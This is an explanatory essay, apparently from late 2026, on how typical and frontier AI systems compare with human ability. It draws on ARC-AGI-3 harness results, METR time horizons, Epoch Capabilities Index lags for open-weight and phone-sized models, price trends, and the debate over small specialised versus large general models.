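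The same distinction applied to an earlier version of the test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, cites a study of 1,729 online workers who averaged 64% on one public set of puzzles, although for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten workers assigned found the solution. On ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A system that scores 100% has therefore done far better than the average person who came to the testing centre.

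In March 2026, frontier systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and determines how much of its earlier work the model can use. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses long histories to fit in its context window.

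The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

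ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking two moves ago. A person who lost their train of thought after every move and had to rely on notes would play badly too. Customers also use deployed systems with memory features like the Provider Adapter's switched on.

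With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it observed that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports the same pattern in a separate agent, which cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games and matched or beat the human baseline on two-thirds of those it cleared. Extra actions on the other cleared levels accounted for less than half of the points it lost.

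TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), an article on a Brazilian technology site, reports that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November, a slight improvement on the previous version's almost perfect result. It says ARC Prize confirmed the score but doesn't name the harness used. It also reports users' complaints that the model stops during long tasks to ask strange questions and repeats steps in loops. These complaints suggest that perfect play in short games doesn't guarantee good work on a long assignment.

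ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems at work. They may also be less unfamiliar to a model than they seem, because its developer has seen the public examples and could generate thousands of similar games for training. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the puzzles, although the prompt never mentioned the colour code. ARC Prize keeps most of the new games private and tries to make each one different, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

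### Default, small and on-device models

GPT-5.6 Luna, ChatGPT's free default, appears to have no published time horizon or ARC-AGI-3 score. The closest model with a score is GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest in the same family, which got 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, according to TNW. Luna would presumably score lower, which would put it far behind GPT-6 Astra and the human baseline at learning new games, at least without the better memory settings.

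The gap between cheap and expensive models looks much smaller on everyday requests. Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranks models with a rating like those used in chess. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the mid-November results, in which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 points. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 1497, at less than 40% of the price per token. Under the usual chess formula, a 29-point difference means voters would prefer the cheaper model's answer about 46% of the time, leaving ties aside.

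IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports similar results from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI designed for everyday work, beat the older GPT-6 Astra on a set of challenging everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. On a coding test, it came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. These results and Arena's votes show that cheaper models are close to the best ones on common requests, but they don't compare either group with people. Sol is also a stronger model than the free default.

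| Comparison | Human reference | Frontier model | Cheaper general model | Model on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Time taken by skilled professionals | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | No known figure for GPT-5.6 Luna | No known figure |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 100% for matching the median successful player on every level | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol); no known figure for Luna | No known figure |
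| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Same | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) | No known figure for Luna | No known figure |
| Arena rating | None | 1526 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1497 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | No known figure |

METR has measured some models below the frontier, including OpenAI's o4-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but its update log lists no model designed for phones. The best evidence on phone-sized models comes from competitions. In 2025 a team from the chip company Nvidia won ARC Prize's contest with a model of 4 billion parameters, close in size to the one on recent iPhones. It solved 24% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, on which people had averaged about 60%. The team trained the model on artificial puzzles and kept adjusting its parameters during the test. Few phone users will do that, so an ordinary phone model would probably score well below 24%.

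ARC Prize (2026) gave the next contest's first prize, for entries up to the end of June, to a small open-source language model that plays ARC-AGI-3 by writing and running programs. It converts the game's state into variables, calls helper functions and checks the result of each move. Small models can evidently make some progress on unfamiliar games if engineers build the right tools around them. Most small models in use have no such tools and do much simpler jobs.

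A text encoder or a face-recognition feature could not attempt these tests. Such systems are less general than people by design, so the only sensible comparison is on their own task, where they may be much faster or more accurate than a person. A high score on that task can still mislead. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. The network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often placed rulers beside the malignant ones. A dermatologist with the same accuracy would not make that mistake, and would be more useful in a clinic that didn't use rulers.

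### What remains weak

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, interviewed experts about what prevents current systems from automating most cognitive work and summarised their answers in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. AISI mostly chose experts who believe that larger versions of today's language models will be enough to reach AGI, so the answers come largely from people who are optimistic about the technology. Some of the post's claims have also held up less well than others. For example, according to the post, people have an advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but METR's later measurements cast doubt on this for software.

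**Learning on the job and long-term memory** are the weaknesses that have shrunk least in the newer results. A new employee absorbs the purpose of the work, colleagues' habits and the lessons of past mistakes, and is usually much better at the job after six months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. It can use what is in its context window, and a company can save notes for it, but AISI says that current systems arguably have no natural way to keep learning from experience by themselves. Some of the experts thought that AGI would be impossible without this ability. GPT-5 also scored zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain profile that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. GPT-6 Astra learned new games quickly, but a game takes only minutes, so this doesn't show that it could keep learning over months in a job.

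AI systems have become more reliable, but not reliable enough for many tasks. IBTimes UK reports, citing OpenAI, that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, that would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. An analyst with that error rate would need someone to check the work, although the article gives no score for human analysts. Small errors also accumulate in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its mistakes, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still have difficulty recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

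People make errors too, but theirs are easier to predict. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost always do simple arithmetic, whereas a model can succeed at one task and fail at a closely related one. *Jagged Intelligence* describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems and found that all the models they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. The models in that study are now old, and the best current ones may not make this mistake. But in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found weaknesses in counting objects in a picture and reasoning about physical space, which most children can do.

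Real workplaces are also less orderly than tests. In an experiment AISI mentions, Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine, and it did not make a profit. Such work is difficult for models partly because developers train them most effectively where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Many business decisions take years to prove right or wrong, and it may never be clear which decision caused the result. METR's tasks and the ARC-AGI-3 games use automatic scoring, so they test models in the kind of setting that suits models best.

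Most of the experts AISI interviewed also said that AI systems lack original scientific insight. This is harder to maintain for mathematics now that OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. Original insight is also a strange requirement for matching ordinary human ability, because most adults never solve an open problem.

Chatbots have no body, so physical work is their most obvious gap. Robots are making progress at particular jobs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That error rate may be acceptable if another machine checks the parts, but the result covers only one task in a controlled place. Physical skill doesn't count if "human-level" refers only to cognitive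 tasks.

### Do these gaps keep every system below human level?

An ordinary adult can join a company, learn a role that nobody has written down, and still know it the following year. If human-level ability includes learning new tasks, a system that cannot retain what it learns arguably falls short of it, even with excellent test results in areas such as programming. This is a strong argument against claims that a model is equivalent to a person, but a weaker argument that the model learns nothing, because GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games from fewer actions than most of the people who finished them.

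People usually reply that the gaps matter little for most work. Many tasks are short and similar to ones other people have done before, so a system can complete them without remembering what happened last month. A company can also write down a lesson once and give it to every instance, but has to train each new employee separately. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores support part of this reply. They differ greatly because better memory handling around the same model removed most of its failures.

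Yet the games last minutes, and the software only had to preserve a short history. METR's results are evidence against extending the reply to whole jobs, because its experts worked without prior context and agents did worse as tasks became messier. A system that matches a freelancer on a well-specified assignment may still be a poor substitute for an employee who knows why the last project failed. The reply is therefore convincing for self-contained tasks, such as translating a letter or fixing a known bug, but unproven for jobs in which people rely on years of context. Nobody has established what share of work falls into each group.

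The dispute matters less for the typical system than for the best one. Cheaper language models built in the same way as frontier models generally share their weaknesses, including fixed parameters and uneven abilities, but are less likely to share their strengths. Only frontier models have shown 12-hour time horizons on software tasks or better-than-human efficiency in new games, and the demonstrations were expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. The test could have included at most 110 of the 135 games, because the other 25 are public, so the run cost at least $171 per game, compared with about $13 for a human player before bonuses.

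The median ChatGPT user has a model that writes fluently and answers questions on far more subjects than any one person could. That breadth makes it better than an ordinary adult at many short tasks, and its weaknesses at long ones rarely show when people send fewer than four messages a day. There is no good evidence that it could learn a new job or work unsupervised for a day. If systems are counted by installations or downloads instead of by users, the typical one is a narrow tool that remains far below human level, even if every frontier model has passed that level.

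## How quickly does frontier ability reach cheap and small systems?

A capability lag is the time a cheaper class of system takes to match a frontier model's ability. In March 2023 GPT-4 was the strongest public model, and it needed a data centre to run. In December 2024 Microsoft released Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters and fits on the graphics card of a gaming computer. It scores higher than GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests, so the lag was 21 months. If most of the gap between common systems and the best ones is due to this lag, the typical general-purpose system will eventually reach the level of today's frontier models. The modest view is better supported if part of the gap is permanent.

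### How ability spreads

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher answers many questions, often writing out its reasoning, and training adjusts the student's parameters until it produces similar answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with its large reasoning model R1 as the teacher and Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, as the student. According to scores compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, the student's score on the science test GPQA Diamond rose from 47% to 62% with no increase in parameters. Its score on MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, rose only from 70% to 74%.

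A company can also distil a competitor's model without permission by sending it questions as an ordinary customer would. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has long complained about this, and that one actor allegedly prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it works. Distillation is most attractive to developers with little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Zhipu's GLM models are nevertheless among the strongest open-weight models. But distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so a developer that relies on it can follow the frontier closely but can't lead it.

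Developers also get more out of small models by training them for longer. In 2022 DeepMind researchers worked out the ratio of training data to parameters that gives the best model for a fixed training budget. This Chinchilla ratio, named after the model they built, ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer that expects millions of users can save money overall by training a smaller model on far more text. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* reports that recent models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio suggests.

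Changes to the architecture help too. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster to run. It still needs enough memory for all 35 billion.

Storing a model's parameters at lower numerical precision reduces the memory it needs. Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes. Rounding to 4 bits brings the average down to about 0.54 bytes, so a 32-billion-parameter model shrinks from 64 gigabytes to about 17. Unlike the original, the rounded version fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. More extreme rounding noticeably lowers the quality of the answers.

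Chips have become cheaper per unit of computing over the long run, but recent trends are less favourable. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, and that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Expensive memory is a particular problem for phones and appliances, because a capable model needs a lot of it even when idle.

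### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single tests are a poor way to measure lags over several years, because the best models eventually get nearly full marks and their scores no longer show differences in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability, so it can compare models from different years that took different tests. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capable than 130.

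Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The trend for models without reasoning was 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found a 90% acceleration in April 2024. In both analyses, the pace of progress roughly doubled. For examples, 15 points a year is a convenient round figure.

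Each model's score is uncertain by a few points. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs from 159 to 165. The frontier gains a little over one point a month, so any one model's lag behind it is uncertain by at least two months in either direction.

### How long the lags are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose parameters are not public. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the models' index scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

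That standard is lenient. If the open-weight model's main score has to be strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months. The average gap in the study was 8 points, which the frontier takes almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of how far open-weight models trailed in ability, and four months is the earliest that one could plausibly claim they had caught up.

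The choice of tests affects the answer as much as the standard does. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 is more than four points ahead of GLM-5.2, and the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before GLM-5.2.

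Lags in particular skills mostly fall in the same range. Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that open-weight models trailed by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI had found a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Governments may come to see a short lag as a danger and try to lengthen it.

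Many open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that models that fit on one gaming card are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Epoch calculated that an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4-bit precision, after setting aside memory for the text in use and for other software. It fitted one trend line to the best models below that limit and another to the frontier, then measured the average distance between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on Arena's user ratings.

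The lag now appears to be at the upper end of that range or beyond it. Two models released in April 2026 that fit on the card, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, have ECI scores that the frontier trend passed 12 and 14 months earlier. The table applies the same calculation to other models.

| Model | Kind of system | ECI score | Release | Frontier trend reached that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
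| GPT-5.6 Luna | ChatGPT's free default by autumn 2026 | 156.2 | July 2026 | January 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Large open-weight model | 152.0 | June 2026 | September 2025 | 9 months |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Very cheap cloud model | 146.3 | March 2026 | May 2025 | 10 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | Fits on a gaming card | 145.0 | April 2026 | March 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemma 4 31B | Fits on a gaming card | 142.4 | April 2026 | January 2025 | 14 months |
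| GPT-5.5 Instant | ChatGPT's default from May 2026 | 143.6 | May 2026 | February 2025 | 14 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Very cheap cloud model | 145.2 | July 2026 | April 2025 | 16 months |

Luna, ChatGPT's free default, is the most important entry because the median ChatGPT user gets it. Its measured lag is surprisingly short, but the true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI gives each model one score regardless of reasoning setting, so Luna's score may reflect more reasoning than free users get in a quick reply. Even so, Luna scores above GPT-5, the frontier model in August 2025.

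Good figures for phones are scarce. The investor Tunguz calculates that a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, matched GPT-4o on the coding test HumanEval after 23 months. HumanEval consists of short, old programming exercises, so this is weak evidence about general ability. A rough estimate from the ECI gives a similar lag. Alibaba released a family of coding models in several sizes in September 2024:

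| Parameters | ECI score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87 |
| 1.5 billion | 102 |
| 3 billion | 107 |
| 7 billion | 113 |
| 14 billion | 116 |
| 32 billion | 119 |

The 3-billion-parameter version, about the size of the model on recent iPhones, scores 12 points below the largest. Frontier models' scores rise by 12 points in about ten months. If the same difference applies today, a phone-sized model is about ten months behind one that fills the memory of a gaming graphics card, and about two years behind the frontier. The half-billion-parameter version would be more than three years behind, although its score is very uncertain.

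These lags have been fairly stable. In early 2023 Meta's 33-billion-parameter LLaMA was 19 points below GPT-4. In April 2026 Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a model of nearly the same size, was 17 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. Over those three years, models of this size gained about 12 points a year, as fast as the frontier.

### Falling prices

A company will give a model to free users, or build it into a cheap product, only if the model costs little to run. Estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 50 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After two years, a job that cost $100 would cost 4 cents at the first rate and between $1 and $4 at the second.

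The estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's figure is the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. It leaves out how many tokens the model uses, so it understates the cost of using a cheap model that writes ten pages of reasoning for every answer. Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of running a whole benchmark at a given level of performance, which includes the extra tokens. Zhu's index, published in August 2026, tracks the price of a completed task, which is the closest of the three to what a buyer pays for. Failed attempts also cost money, so a model that charges 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per completed task, plus the effort of finding out which attempts failed.

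The number of tokens in each answer makes a large difference to its cost. Epoch AI found that the average output of reasoning models was growing fivefold each year. If the price per token falls to a tenth but the newest model writes five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. A customer who always moves to the newest model may therefore see little of the saving, while one who is content with last year's ability gets nearly all of it.

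Prices have also fallen at very different speeds for different tasks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives only a minimum for the general trend. It reports that prices fell by a factor of more than 10 between April 2023 and March 2025, which is at least a little over threefold a year. Even at this slowest rate, something that costs a dollar today would cost about one cent in four years. All the estimates imply that a given ability becomes cheap enough for free products, though they differ on whether this takes one year or several.

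### A constant lag and a fixed human bar

Suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year and a class of cheap systems trails it by 18 months. As long as the pace and the lag stay the same, the cheap systems remain 15 × 1.5 = 22.5 points below the frontier. That is slightly more than the 21 points between GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 and GPT-5, so users who tried both a cheap system and a frontier one would notice the difference.

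They still pass every fixed level that the frontier passes. Epoch AI's table has no score for a person, so the example needs an invented one. Let an ordinary adult score 180, and let t be the number of years after August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150:

frontier = 150 + 15t

cheap system = 150 + 15(t − 1.5) = 127.5 + 15t

The frontier reaches 180 after two years, and the cheap system after three and a half.

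| Date | Frontier | Cheap system | Cheap system compared with the frontier | Cheap system compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 150 | 127.5 | 22.5 below | 52.5 below |
| August 2027 | 180 | 157.5 | 22.5 below | 22.5 below |
| February 2029 | 202.5 | 180 | 22.5 below | equal |
| August 2031 | 240 | 217.5 | 22.5 below | 37.5 above |

A different human score changes the dates but not the 18 months between them. A system can therefore be far below the frontier without being far below human ability. In 2031 a reviewer could truthfully call the cheap system primitive compared with the best ones, even though it would outperform nearly everyone who used it. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says they are in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This accurately describes competition between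 developers, but it doesn't apply to the comparison with people, whose abilities aren't rising by 15 points a year.

The argument holds even if the two speeds differ. If the cheap system gained only 12 points a year, it would reach 180 almost four and a half years after August 2025, instead of three and a half. The lag at the human level would grow from 18 months to about 28, and it would be longer still at higher levels. The cheap system would stay below human level permanently only if its progress stopped somewhere under 180. Anyone who defends the modest view by pointing to the limits of cheap systems has to argue for such a ceiling, or for a lag so long that the eventual catch-up makes no practical difference.

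The frontier also has to reach human level first. Distillation copies abilities that a teacher model already has, so if no model ever learns a job over months as a new employee does, cheap systems can't get that ability through distillation. A high ECI score would not make up for the missing ability.

### What small models can store

A model with 4 billion parameters at 4-bit precision takes up about 2.2 gigabytes. However it is trained, it can't hold more information than that, and some of the space has to go to grammar, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. Larger models can store more. Better algorithms can fit more knowledge into a small model, but only up to this limit.

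Some test scores fit this picture. In August 2025 the Chinese company Tencent released Hunyuan 4B, which scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini 11 months earlier. On the broader exam MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, close to Claude 2.1, which was 20 months old. The lag was almost twice as long on the test where wide knowledge mattered more. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 61% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro, level with GPT-4o from a year earlier. Doubling the size is unlikely to explain all of that improvement, so training evidently matters a good deal too. For that reason, and because some of the scores come from the developers, these results don't show how capable models of this size can become.

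Limited knowledge also puts a small model at a bigger disadvantage against a frontier model than against a person. No adult remembers the contents of an encyclopedia, and a phone with web access can look facts up. A more serious problem for the capable view is that some kinds of reasoning might require a large model too. The coding models in the table above gained 15 points when they grew from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, but only 3 points when they grew from 14 to 32 billion. This suggests that very small models lose general ability as well as facts, which would affect the chips in toys and household appliances first.

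### Scores inflated by training towards tests

Developers can raise a model's score by training it on questions similar to those in a public test. The model then looks more capable than it is in ordinary use, and the measured lag is too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, looked for this effect in 17 benchmarks, eight of which kept their questions private. For each benchmark, it set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later.

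Open-weight models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since. According to the analysis, the lag in real work is probably longer still, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark results. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely than large ones to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the lag for models that run on a gaming card may also be longer in practice than the measured 6 to 12 months.

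Inflation may not explain the whole difference. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. A few of the private benchmarks were also partly exposed to developers of closed models, which may have led those models to pass some thresholds too early.

If test scores overstate cheap systems' ability by a constant amount, those systems will pass a human level later than they appear to, but they will still pass it. When scores rise by 15 points a year, a cheap model whose score is 5 points too high reaches that level four months later than it seems to. A growing error would be worse for the capable view. If developers became steadily better at passing tests without making their models more useful, cheap systems could appear to keep pace with the frontier while falling further behind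 at the work people give them.

### Frontier gains that need long computation

Much recent progress comes from letting models compute for longer before they answer. This ability is harder to move onto a small device than knowledge stored in the parameters during training, because the device has to do the extra computation for every question.

Two models that OpenAI released within two weeks of each other in spring 2026 show the difference. GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends a lot of computation on each answer, scored 161.7 on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Instant, which answers quickly, scored 143.6. That 18-point gap equals about 15 months of progress at the frontier. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so some of the gap may come from differences other than computing time.

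Long answers also use up memory, because a model keeps a record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090 assumes about 8,000 tokens of text, which need a cache of 6.6 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, which would need a cache of 15 gibibytes. The remaining memory would then hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters, unless the user compresses the cache.

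Time is a tighter limit on phones. If a phone produces 20 tokens a second, an answer that needs 20,000 tokens takes almost 17 minutes and uses a good part of the battery. Few people would wait that long, so the phone's maker has to limit the model to short answers. A small reasoning model might therefore match an older frontier model in a laboratory and still be much less capable on a phone. Cloud systems don't have a phone's memory and battery limits, but long answers still cost money to produce, so free users usually get short answers too.

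Faster chips and better training should shorten the wait. Models can also learn to reach the same answer in fewer steps, and a student model can be trained on only its teacher's shortest solutions. This obstacle seems more likely to add delay than to limit small systems permanently, except on devices whose power supply will never allow much computation, such as battery-powered sensors.

### Systems that nobody replaces

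The lags above are for the newest model in each class, but the typical system in use may be much older. Chatbots are the exception, because providers update them centrally. When OpenAI moved free ChatGPT users from GPT-5.5 Instant to Luna, the default model's ECI score rose by almost 13 points, equivalent to nearly a year of frontier progress.

Hardware that people already own can also run better models over time. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, follows the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. The best open-weight model it could run scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in 2024 and 47 in 2026. Someone who bought the laptop in 2024 could have had most of that progress by downloading a newer model. But this laptop is unusually powerful. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory has much less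 room for a better model, and most people, unlike this laptop's owner, will never choose a model for themselves.

Ahmad Osman, a speaker at the AI Engineer conference, forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in late 2027 (AI Engineer, 2026). He calls this conservative, and ECI scores also suggest an earlier date. The frontier trend reached GLM-5.2's score in September 2025, so if models on a gaming card lag by 12 to 14 months, one would match it around the end of 2026. Either way, the improvement would reach cards that people had bought years earlier.

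Appliances, cars and industrial machines often have no such route. Suppose owners keep each machine for 12 years and replace machines at a steady rate, and the AI inside never changes after manufacture. The median machine in use is then six years old. If its model was two years behind the frontier when the machine was new, it is now eight years behind, or 120 points at 15 points a year. The median machine would still pass a given human level eight years after the frontier did, provided manufacturers kept putting the best small general model they could into each new machine. An internet connection could remove most of the delay by sending requests to a larger model in the cloud.

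That condition does not hold for most of the narrow systems in use today. A face-unlock feature or a text encoder from 2022 is designed for one job, and a better version would do that job faster or with fewer mistakes. Such a feature could be no more general after twenty years of frontier progress, even if a chip in the same device could run a model that outperforms the device's owner.

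## Will buyers choose small specialised systems or large general ones?

As AI ability gets cheaper, the typical system could be a capable one, but companies and households decide whether to pay for it. Size and purpose vary separately, so buyers have more options than small specialised systems and large general ones. A small model can chat about any subject, and a company can restrict a frontier model to sorting invoices.

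### The case for small models

The best-known argument for small models is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the chip company Nvidia. An agent calls a language model many times to finish one job. A travel-booking agent might make separate calls to work out what the customer wants, choose a tool, fill in the airline's form and write the confirmation. Most of these calls are narrow and repetitive, yet developers usually send them all to one large general model. The paper proposes sending most of them to small models and keeping a large one for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

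"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough for one user. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Some already matched much larger models at the skills agents need. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched models with 30 billion at common-sense reasoning and writing code, and ran about 15 times faster. An 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce beat GPT-4o at calling tools.

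Small models are also cheaper. The paper estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Retraining a small model takes only a few hours of GPU time, so a company can add a behaviour overnight. An agent's ordinary work supplies the training data, and 10,000 to 100,000 recorded model calls are usually enough to train a specialised model.

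The third claim is that small models fit the work better. The program around an agent needs each reply in an exact format, and a stray bracket can stop the program. Belcak and colleagues argue that a small model trained on one format is less likely to use the wrong one than a general model that can produce many.

The paper estimates the share of calls that small models could handle in three open-source agents: about 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates office workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen. The researchers judged these shares from what each agent does, without swapping the models and measuring the results.

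Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument because it develops some of the small models that the paper praises, as well as software for running them on personal computers. It also sells the chips that run large models in data centres, so it could profit either way. The claims still need independent tests.

Belcak and colleagues take seriously the objection that large general models may be cheaper to run because many customers share them, and they accept that the question is unsettled. A central provider can keep its chips busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company that runs its own specialised model also pays for the hours when nobody uses it. Suppose a small model costs a twentieth as much per answer as a large one when the chips for both are fully busy. If the small model's chip is busy 3% of the time and the large model's 60%, the two cost the same per answer.

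Even if buyers chose only small models, the modest view could still be wrong. The paper defines "small" by what consumer devices can run, so the models that count as small will improve as the devices do. If a laptop in 2035 can run a model as able as an ordinary adult, a world full of small models would fit the capable view.

### General ability from many bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that society could have general AI without building a general agent. People value AI for services such as translating a letter, driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and each service needs only some abilities. When customers want something new, developers build another service, and AI can increasingly do that work. Together, these services could eventually perform any task that a single general intelligence could. Drexler concludes that self-improving general agents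 "offer no compelling value".

His example of how breadth arises is a self-driving car that talks to its passengers. Its makers would combine separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and language understanding. They would also have a reason to keep each component focused, because optimising a system for a bounded task tends to remove computing the task does not need.

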